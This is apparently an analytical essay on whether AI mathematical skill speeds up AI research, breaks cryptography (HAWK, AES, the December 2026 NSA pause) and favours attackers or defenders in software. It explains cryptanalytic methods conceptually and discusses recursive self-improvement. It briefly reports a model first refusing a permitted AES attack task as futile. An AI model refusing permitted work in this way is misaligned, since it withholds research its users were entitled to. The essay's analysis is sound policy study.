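If a model's mathematics score is *g* + *u* and its programming score is *g* + *v*, the two scores can be highly correlated because they share *g*. When the three terms are independent, and *g* has a variance of 9 across models while *u* and *v* each have a variance of 1, the correlation is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. But training that raises only *u* leaves the programming score unchanged.

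In the audit by Huan and colleagues, four Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 0, 3.3, 8.0 and 10.7 on AIME24, a mathematics benchmark, and 0.4, 7.8, 15.3 and 28.6 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.97, although the models had not yet received the extra mathematical training that the audit studied. Four models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but they are enough to show that size and general training can produce a strong correlation between mathematics and coding scores.

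A correlation can still serve as a warning, like Yudkowsky's canary, so a jump in a model's mathematics performance is a reason to test its software skills. But a correlation can't show what would happen if a company stopped training on mathematics. That requires an experiment that changes only the training of the same starting model, as in the work on Qwen3-14B-Base.

### From exam questions to long tasks

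ACPBench, LiveCodeBench and GPQA all consist of separate problems, and ACPBench's planning questions are short. A harmful project, such as breaking into a company's network, may take hundreds of steps, each depending on what happened before. None of these experiments measured whether training on mathematics alone improves that kind of work.

Training on mathematics could matter a great deal for long tasks even if it improves each step only slightly. A model that completes each step correctly 98% of the time has only a 13% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error. At 99.5%, the chance is 61%. These figures assume that any error ruins the task, so a model that has learned to notice and correct its mistakes would do better. Mathematical training seems to teach checking and backtracking, among other habits, so it could plausibly help models complete longer tasks.

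Skills learned from mathematics may not transfer fully to tasks such as working in a computer network, where conditions change, other people react, and a mistake may not show up until much later. A proof doesn't change while the model works on it, and a proof assistant reports every error. A model could be very good at correcting algebra and still fail to notice that an administrator had changed a password.

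The systems behind the mathematical results of 2026 worked on problems for long periods. But general models are trained on programming, computer use and many other tasks as well as mathematics, so their success doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. To test this, researchers could take a model that can already reason at length and use a computer, train one copy on more mathematics and another on something unrelated, and give both the same multi-day projects.

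## Whether mathematical ability speeds up AI research

AI research consists of long projects that are unlike exam questions. It also matters more for risk than most work, because a model that speeds it up makes other abilities arrive sooner too. If mathematical skill helps a lot with AI research, then S, the harm from abilities that come with mathematics, is larger than one would estimate from the gains in programming and science scores.

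### Where mathematics enters the work

A researcher might suspect that a new training rule would let models learn from less data. To find out, she has to decide that the idea is worth testing, design an experiment, write the code, run it on expensive chips and work out what the results mean.

Mathematics could help her choose the question if a theory predicted which ideas would work. It helps with the design in a more routine way. Training runs vary by chance, so she needs several with each rule. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, she needs about

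n ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

runs with each rule, where σ is the typical chance variation between runs and δ is the improvement she hopes to find. If the two are equal, she needs 16 runs with each rule, and if the improvement is half as large, she needs 64. Similar statistics tell her what to conclude afterwards. This is textbook material, so a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis has little advantage here over one that can't.

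Skill at proofs may also help with writing code, since training on mathematics often improves programming. But running experiments mostly takes chips and time, and mathematics can reduce these only by making the computation more efficient, as Google has tried to do.

### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by trial and error. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. Language models suggest changes, the scoring program tests each new version, and the system uses the better ones as starting points for further changes.

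Most of the arithmetic in training an AI model consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the AI system of that name found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Since 1969, the best method that also extended to larger matrices had needed 49. The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% and beat it on about 20%.

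The improvement in Gemini's training came from more ordinary engineering. To multiply large grids, a chip has to cut them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip's memory and the shape of the grids. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing tile sizes that made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster on average and cut total training time by 1%. The rule left the mathematical operation unchanged. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

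These figures suggest that the code took up only about 5% of Gemini's training time. Running a task 23% faster cuts its time by 19% (1 / 1.23 = 0.81), and 19% of 5% is about 1%. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and said that each round of self-improvement took months. The saving in labour was larger, since days of automated search replaced several months of engineering. The 1% is a poor guide to what such a system could do today, because AlphaEvolve worked better with stronger models and the Gemini 2.0 models it ran on are now long out of date.

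Google has since used AlphaEvolve more widely. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, engineers regularly use it to design the company's next AI chips. In two days it found rules for managing fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models (the design behind most language models). Klarna's code may have had more room for improvement than Gemini's, which specialists had already tuned. Other groups can use the method too. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

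AlphaEvolve is good evidence that automated search can speed up AI development, but weak evidence that skill at proofs can. It did well at both mathematics and engineering because a computer could score the answers in both. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) reports results on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve did best when small improvements in the score led gradually to a good answer, and it sometimes struggled otherwise.

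People still had to decide what to score. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Much of AI research has no good scoring rule at the start, because researchers don't yet know what a useful result would look like.

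### Designing experiments and choosing questions

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, using eight open-ended problems typical of research at leading AI companies. The model under test decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming, so programming skill gave a model no advantage. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. The standard for each problem was the best attempt by a human expert. In total, 24 experts took part, with at least two per problem.

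Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, so it would need about 17 hours of chip time to reach a score that took an expert 40. Because there were only eight problems, this estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

The efficiency of the best models, meaning how soon they reach a given result, had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Reaching results sooner is valuable to a company that runs thousands of experiments, though it may not produce ideas that earlier models would have missed.

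Jaffe and Sherburn gave every model its research problem, so their test doesn't measure how well models choose problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to measuring this by showing models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and checking how often each model preferred the one that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 percentage points, so the score is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. Researchers can be wrong about which ideas will work, so disagreeing with them isn't always a mistake. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* uses the rate at which papers gather citations instead of expert opinion, but that may reward fashionable work.

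Mathematics is different because people have already posed many of its most important questions. Alpöge, for example, already knew that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving. Even a spectacular record in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that an AI can choose good questions. There are some signs that AI can help with ideas too. Tao, who worked on the 67-problem study, wrote two further papers inspired by objects that AlphaEvolve had constructed, although in both cases a person recognised what was interesting about the objects.

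### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about AI research as a whole comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

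METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this estimate on an index of scores from many tests, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively guessed that AI help accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

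Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, which is an informed judgment by people who saw confidential data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

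The speed-up matters under Anthropic's safety policy. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that Anthropic reaches the policy's threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought METR's findings showed that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning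 threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Doubling overall progress requires much more than a doubling of what researchers do. Suppose better software contributes *s* to yearly progress and larger training runs contribute *c*. To double the total without speeding up the growth of training runs, software has to contribute

2(*s* + *c*) − *c* = 2*s* + *c*

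If *c* is half of *s*, software progress must be 2.5 times as fast, and if they are equal, it must be three times as fast. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra's simple model treats labour and experiments as equally important, so labour has to grow by the square of the software speed-up. She assumes a speed-up of two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Because good ideas become harder to find, she raises this to roughly ten times, but stresses that the figure is very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

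Experimental computing power may deserve a large part of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a similar model:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, the company has a strong reason to give them *K* times as much computing power. AI then accounts for 55% of the speed-up. Taking 55% of METR's 80% leaves 44% for AI. The speed-up would have been smaller without the extra chips, so Tadepalli favours rules that limit research computing. One could still call AI the underlying cause, since the company may have bought the chips only because AI made its researchers more productive.

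### How much of this is due to mathematics

Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the speedup comes from mathematical ability, and METR's 80% figure covers every kind of help from AI. The available hints suggest that the speedup comes mainly from coding. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article, relays a comment from an Anthropic researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". One remark is weak evidence, but it is consistent with AI companies using these models mostly for coding.

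AI's coding ability probably speeds up AI research more than its mathematical ability does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers spend half their time on code and 5% on mathematical derivations. If AI did all the coding instantly, they would finish twice as fast, but if it did only the derivations instantly, they would finish about 1.05 times as fast (1 / 0.95). Better mathematics would have a large effect only if it produced ideas that changed the rest of the work.

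Mathematics may have contributed more through training. In an experiment by Ren and colleagues, training a model on mathematics improved its programming 60% as much as training it on programming did. A leading company trains its models on both, so the extra benefit from mathematics is probably smaller.

The training methods also matter. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best models' scores accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around when companies began to rely on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Mathematics was a natural place to develop these methods, but METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so its baseline already includes nearly all of that faster growth. That growth therefore can't explain a further doubling after October 2025.

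Some of the progress METR measured may be progress in mathematics. The index covers tasks with clear answers, such as mathematical problems. If scores in mathematics rose especially fast, the index would rise without anyone's research getting faster. Anthropic or METR could test this by recalculating the index without mathematical problems and checking whether the doubling remains.

### What theory has contributed to deep learning

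On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that better software cuts the computing power needed to train a model of the same ability to about a sixth each year. This progress leaves less room for mathematics than the word "algorithmic" might suggest, because the term covers almost any improvement other than a larger training run, including better data and training methods, and researchers have found most of these improvements by experiment.

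*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives two prominent examples. In 2017 and 2018, developers replaced the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, which made a huge difference. In 2022, they corrected a mistake about how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. In both cases, researchers found the answer by building models and measuring how well they worked, without a theorem to derive it from in advance.

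The usual exception is muP, a method Greg Yang and Edward Hu developed for choosing the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves a model's parameters. The best learning rate for a small model often fails for a large one, and trying many values on a large model is very expensive.

The core of the argument is short. In one layer of a network, each output is a sum of *n* inputs, each multiplied by a parameter. Under a common training method called Adam, a step moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate η, and the movements tend to reinforce one another. The output therefore changes by about

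change ≈ *n* × η

If a developer widens the layer from 256 inputs to 4,096 and keeps η the same, each step changes the output about 16 times as much, which can make training unstable. Dividing η by 16 keeps the change the same size. muP provides such adjustments for the whole network, so developers can find good settings on a small model and use them on a large one.

Mathematics could speed up AI research considerably in this way, by replacing expensive experiments with a calculation. Companies would value more results like this one. Kaplan still describes computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a theory that made half the experiments unnecessary would be like doubling the supply of chips available to run them.

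However, better provers may not produce many such results. muP works partly because it concerns the sizes of numbers inside a network, which depend little on what the network is learning. Most questions about capability do depend on the data, and nobody has a mathematical description of everything people write on the internet. A prover can work out what follows from assumptions about data, but researchers still need experiments to learn whether the assumptions are true. For most of deep learning's history, the lack of good assumptions was probably a more serious obstacle than the time and effort proofs required.

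### Whether mathematics is ahead

AI is further along in mathematics than in AI research. The best evidence of progress in AI research is that models do some steps better than experts and make a company's researchers much faster. Nobody has shown publicly that a model can choose its own questions and run a leading company's research programme.

Kumar predicted a period in which verification would improve faster than AI research, but that period will probably be shorter than he expected. Cotra thinks METR's findings point to much earlier dates than those projected by AI Futures, the group whose forecasts Kumar used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until AI can fully take over its own improvement. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Still, Cotra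 and Mowshowitz both call the extrapolation naive, and the steady trend in Jaffe and Sherburn's final scores is a reason to doubt it.

Even a constant speed-up would greatly shorten the time between near-superhuman mathematics and a superhuman AI researcher, which Kumar's forecasts put at 21 months. If the forecasters assumed the old pace of progress, the gap would be 15 months at METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times that pace, and ten and a half months at twice the old pace. They probably allowed for some acceleration already, so the real reduction may be smaller. But much of a ten-month gap could pass before anyone built the tools Kumar wanted for turning safety questions into theorems.

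## What AI mathematics has done to cryptography

Better mathematics affects AI research only indirectly, but it can do direct harm in cryptography because the codes that protect payments, passwords and private messages are safe only while certain mathematical problems stay hard to solve. During 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses that human experts had missed in codes. In December, US officials issued a public warning about such findings, and journalists reported that the government had asked AI companies to stop looking for more weaknesses.

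### Why codes depend on hard problems

In a symmetric cipher, the sender and receiver share one secret key. If the key is 128 bits (zeros and ones) long, an attacker who can only guess must try up to 2¹²⁸ keys. Each extra bit doubles the work, so cryptographers measure a cipher's strength in bits. An attack that removes ten bits of strength makes breaking the cipher about a thousand times faster.

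Public-key cryptography is for people who have never agreed on a secret. Each publishes one key and keeps another private. RSA is one of the two main methods in use. In a tiny example, Alice multiplies the primes 2 and 11 and publishes the result, 22, along with the number 3. Her private key is 7. To sign the message 4, she calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 22 and keeps the remainder, 16. Anyone can check this signature with the public numbers, since 16³ = 4,096 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message, when divided by 22.

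The private key is 7 because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (2 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 10. Anyone who can split 22 into 2 and 11 can therefore find the private key and forge Alice's signature. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a way to split those in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The other main method, elliptic-curve cryptography, relies instead on a problem about points on a curve.

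Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Pimpale argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (September 2026) that public-key encryption rests on shaky assumptions and that AI mathematics might break it. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not settle the question, because factoring large numbers could still be easy.

Mathematicians already know that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. The replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, rely on other problems. Many of these involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

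Cryptography can also fail because a programmer implemented an algorithm incorrectly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a general model, had already found such errors in several major cryptographic libraries. A programmer can usually fix these bugs, and they don't affect other programs that implement the algorithm correctly. But a flaw in the algorithm's mathematics affects every program that uses it, including programs formally proven to follow it exactly. The only remedies are longer keys or a different algorithm.

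### HAWK and AES

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found mathematical flaws. The more serious was in HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature method. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by the US standards institute, NIST, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

HAWK hides its private key by presenting a lattice in disguise. To forge signatures, an attacker has to work out how the disguised lattice lines up with the plain one. Earlier researchers had proved that this would be easier for anyone who found a certain kind of symmetry, a change that leaves the lattice looking the same, as a quarter turn does with a square grid. They had not settled whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice, and Mythos found one.

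The expected number of steps needed to attack HAWK-256, the small version, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. At a billionth of a second per step, the attack would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as strong as its designers had intended. Its main attraction was efficiency, so needing longer keys probably ends its chances of becoming a standard.

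The second result concerned AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. AES scrambles data by repeating an operation called a round, and its 128-bit version has ten rounds. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to estimate the safety margin. Mythos improved an attack on seven rounds by building on a method called meet-in-the-middle.

This method saves time by using memory. Suppose somebody encrypts a message twice, with two different 20-bit keys. Trying every pair of keys takes 2⁴⁰ attempts, or about a trillion. An attacker who knows one message and its encrypted form can instead encrypt the message with every possible first key, store the results in a table, and decrypt the encrypted form with every possible second key until a result matches one in the table. That takes about two million operations.

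In one stage of the earlier attack on AES, the attacker had to try 256 values and look each one up in such a table. Mythos devised a fingerprint of the data that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but with some further improvements the whole attack became 200 to 800 times faster.

The attack remains impractical because the attacker must first get 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted with the same key, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. The full cipher has three more rounds than the version attacked, and HAWK was not in use, so neither result affected any deployed system.

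Each result took about a week and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. The results needed some human help, but very little of it was mathematical. Mythos spent about 60 hours on HAWK, guided by a researcher who knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. The researcher mostly advised on organisation, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together, and one dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work.

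The model first refused to try attacking AES, on the grounds that the cipher was too well studied for anyone to improve on existing attacks. A researcher told it to look for publishable results and not to settle for easy ones, and three days later it had the main idea.

Checking took much more human effort. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it and seeing that it recovers a key. The AES attack can't be run, so two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, spent nearly a month satisfying themselves that it was correct. Anthropic expects human checkers to become a bottleneck in academic cryptography. A Lean proof could help if an expert checked the specification.

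Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thought the HAWK result was far more important than the one on AES, which he called a modest improvement on work from 2013. He was struck that Mythos had found the HAWK attack by applying known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it, without inventing new mathematics. The same thoroughness could expose weaknesses in the many other cryptographic schemes that have had less scrutiny than HAWK.

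Signs of this had already appeared in July. Mythos had found a way to recover a key from 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best published attack needed 2⁸⁶ steps. The full version of LEA was unaffected, as were SHA-1 and Salsa20, two older designs against which Mythos gained less than a factor of ten.

Anthropic worked with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin on CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark of many ciphers for models to attack, so that others could measure this ability. According to Anthropic, models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier. The benchmark could show whether models keep improving this quickly and whether open-weight models are catching up.

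Research of this kind can also increase trust in a code. In the 1990s, two engineers at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, generated the numbers used to build the elliptic curves that NIST approved. Nobody could remember how they had done it, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic traced the numbers in October 2026 to an ordinary random number generator that had used the time as its starting point. This suggests that the engineers were honest, but it doesn't rule out a weakness that nobody knew about.

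### The events of December 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic published papers about a possible quantum attack on structured lattices, which have extra regularity that makes codes faster. The attack attracted attention because NIST's main post-quantum standards use structured lattices. The MIT cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser said it would need a quantum computer of astronomical size. Many people then confused these papers with separate, unpublished findings.

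The NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices first announced on 2 December that AI companies had privately disclosed unpublished findings affecting some cryptography now in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA separately told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum codes. In its guidance, the NSA did not say that anyone had broken a particular code. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the faster move the same day.

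A day later, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported. It also called for new estimates of how long the older codes would last. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the statement names no algorithms and appears to concern only the published papers.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed part of the story in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They also said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on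 widely used codes. They did not mention a pause in research.

The pause is known only from press reports. On 3 December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to stop their cryptography research and to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report at the time.

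Two reports on 6 December differ on whether all the companies paused their work. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes for Axios that the government asked the companies to pause but that it is unclear whether all of them did. A Reuters story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. The sources said Google's work stopped in November, and one said Anthropic had been waiting since October.

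The reports may describe the same events. According to the joint statement, the companies test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and a company could keep doing that after it stopped searching for new attacks. Journalists might disagree about whether to call this a pause. But nobody outside the companies and the government can tell how much work stopped.

Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and the agency might get to see important findings first. It was unclear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

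### What the companies may have found

Nobody has officially said which codes are affected. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Soghoian cites two more specific suggestions. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works without a quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, a NIST-approved curve, was broken.

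Cryptographers may call a code "broken" once any attack beats its intended strength, even if nobody could carry the attack out. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new attack took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years, so there would be no immediate threat. If a later discovery cut the number to 2⁸⁰, the same machine would need two weeks.

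These figures are invented, but they show how the officials could be right both to deny an immediate threat and to call for urgent action. VandeHei similarly reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The HAWK attack removed 26 bits in one step, though P-256 rests on a different problem that experts have studied for much longer.

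### Whether to keep looking for weaknesses

People who favour more research point out that cryptographers have always trusted a code because many people have tried and failed to break it. During NIST's earlier post-quantum competition, researchers broke the candidate SIKE in an hour on a laptop. The break embarrassed SIKE's designers but didn't harm the public, because nobody depended on it yet.

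Green argued in July that AI had become good at finding weaknesses in codes at an unusually convenient time. The world was already replacing its public-key codes because of quantum computers, so any weakness AI found in the new ones would be known before most people relied on them. He was less worried about symmetric ciphers, whose designs are deliberately messy and hard to untangle. Public-key codes need much neater mathematics, and only a few suitable problems are known. He thought too few people had studied these problems for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist.

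Green's argument applies well to HAWK but less well to the December findings, which affect codes that people already use and cannot replace quickly. He also said his optimism would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems at once.

Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) addresses the newer findings. She supports keeping dangerous details private while people prepare, and wants AI companies to coordinate more closely with security agencies. But she opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

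Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress of its own, VandeHei reports. On this view, a company that searches for weaknesses creates what an adversary wants, possibly years before most organisations have replaced their codes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make decisions about codebreaking research.

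Some of the damage would also be irreversible. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Suppose a hospital needs its records to stay secret for ten years and takes four years to replace its encryption. Records it sends just before the change must stay secret until year 14, so an attack that becomes practical in year eight would expose them even though the hospital upgraded in year four. Signatures are less vulnerable to this, because a forger usually needs a working attack while people still accept the old method.

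The disagreement depends partly on how an adversary is most likely to get a method of attack. A pause leaves less to steal if theft is the main route, but it only gives the adversary time to catch up if its own researchers would find the same weaknesses with their own AI. According to one of Reuters' sources, the pause has set Anthropic back nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese developers kept working at the same pace, about a month of the lead would remain, though a lead in general ability may not be the same as a lead in cryptography.

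Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with strong models could find them too. This is the best evidence that such weaknesses will not stay secret for long. Theft could still matter, because even a few months' head start could be valuable to a spy agency.

A broad pause would also stop attacks that find flaws in codes before people rely on them. If AI companies had not been testing codes in early 2026, NIST might have approved HAWK, and people might have started using it before anyone found the flaw. Keeping methods secret and limiting what customers can do with a model would let this testing continue. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are doing both.

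Another problem with the proposed first look for the NSA is that the agency, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, may sometimes prefer to keep a weakness for its own use. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the latest weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information could answer.

### How fast people can change their codes

Finding a weakness early helps only those who can act on it. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, which brings the work forward by several years. Few organisations have as much money or as many engineers. According to Matishak and Martin, an executive order that President Trump signed in June gives US agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 to change those systems' signatures, and until 2035 to finish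 everything else.

NIST says it will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older codes. But Soghoian fears a rushed version of the effort to fix the year-2000 bug, without the years of planning and testing, and warns that upgrades could take important systems offline. He also thinks that official silence makes this worse, because organisations that don't know which codes are weak cannot decide what to replace first.

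The new codes may also need replacing one day. Anthropic said its lattice papers have no practical consequences for today's systems but lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, therefore treats the ability to switch codes quickly as the real measure of readiness. If an organisation builds this ability during the current move, the next one will be much cheaper.

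### How far this counts against neutrality

The December findings are the best evidence so far that mathematical ability is not neutral in itself. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses lie in mathematics rather than in anyone's software, so a written description of the method could help an attacker directly. Both companies now act on that risk by restricting certain mathematical results and trying to stop their models from producing more. How serious the risk is depends on the resources the attacks require, which the companies have not disclosed.

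It is less clear that better formal reasoning was responsible. Mythos is a general model, and its work on HAWK included reading the research literature, writing software and running experiments. A specialised prover could have done only part of this. Researchers had already shown that a symmetry in HAWK's lattice would matter, so a person might have asked a prover whether one existed and got a useful answer. With AES, the hard part was thinking of the fingerprint, and nobody could have asked for a proof about it beforehand.

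No published experiment shows how much mathematical training, as opposed to training on programming or long tasks, improves a model's skill at breaking codes. CryptanalysisBench would make such an experiment possible.

Whether the gain is neutral on balance depends on who is using the codes. A quantum computer would eventually have broken RSA and elliptic curves anyway, so AI mostly changes when the danger arrives and how soon people prepare. Organisations that upgrade in 2027 because of the warning may be safer than they would have been without it, while those that wait until 2035 may be exposed for longer.

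## Whether theorem proving helps software attackers or defenders more

Attackers usually break into computers through mistakes in ordinary software rather than mathematical flaws in encryption. For example, a program that mishandles an unusual file may let a stranger take control of the machine it runs on. A good theorem prover could help an attacker find such a mistake, but it could also help a defender show that a program contains none.

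### Searching for one flaw

An attacker starts with an existing program and needs to find one input that makes it misbehave. With a prover, the attacker can show that no input in a large group will work and skip that group, instead of having to test its inputs one by one.

Suppose a program accepts 1,024 different inputs and exactly one of them triggers a flaw. Testing them one at a time takes up to 1,024 trials. If a theorem prover can always show which half of the remaining inputs includes the one that triggers the flaw, ten proofs are enough, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves 1. With 2⁶⁴ inputs, 64 proofs would replace up to 18 billion billion trials.

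This comparison makes the prover look better than it is, because a trial only requires running the program once. A proof about 512 inputs has to account for everything the program might do with any of them, and finding it could take longer than running 512 trials. Proof becomes worthwhile when there are far too many inputs to test.

The defender has a larger search to do. Write bad(P, x) if input x makes program P misbehave:

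attacker: given P, find an x for which bad(P, x) is true

defender: find a P for which bad(P, x) is false for every x

The attacker searches through inputs to one program, while the defender searches through possible programs and has to consider every attack on each. But defenders can reuse parts they have already proved correct and learn from each failure. If every new attack defeats half of the remaining designs, ten attacks reduce 1,024 designs to one. When a team proves a file-reading library correct, others who use the library in their programs don't have to repeat that work.

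Once a defender has proved that no input can make a program behave in a specified harmful way, a better prover won't help an attacker find such an input. If both sides had perfect provers, defenders would win wherever they could state exactly what they wanted to prevent. Attackers gain most before provers are that good, when provers can already expose flaws in existing programs but most owners have proved nothing about theirs.

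### Software that carries its own proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose a way to give defenders this advantage. Their proposal builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program arrives with a formal proof that it meets a specification. The recipient's computer checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof passes.

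Producing such a program requires finding a suitable algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would make humans responsible for the specification, with AI helping them to make it complete, and leave the other steps to AI. AI would not write the proof checker, which can be very small. One for the proof language Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python.

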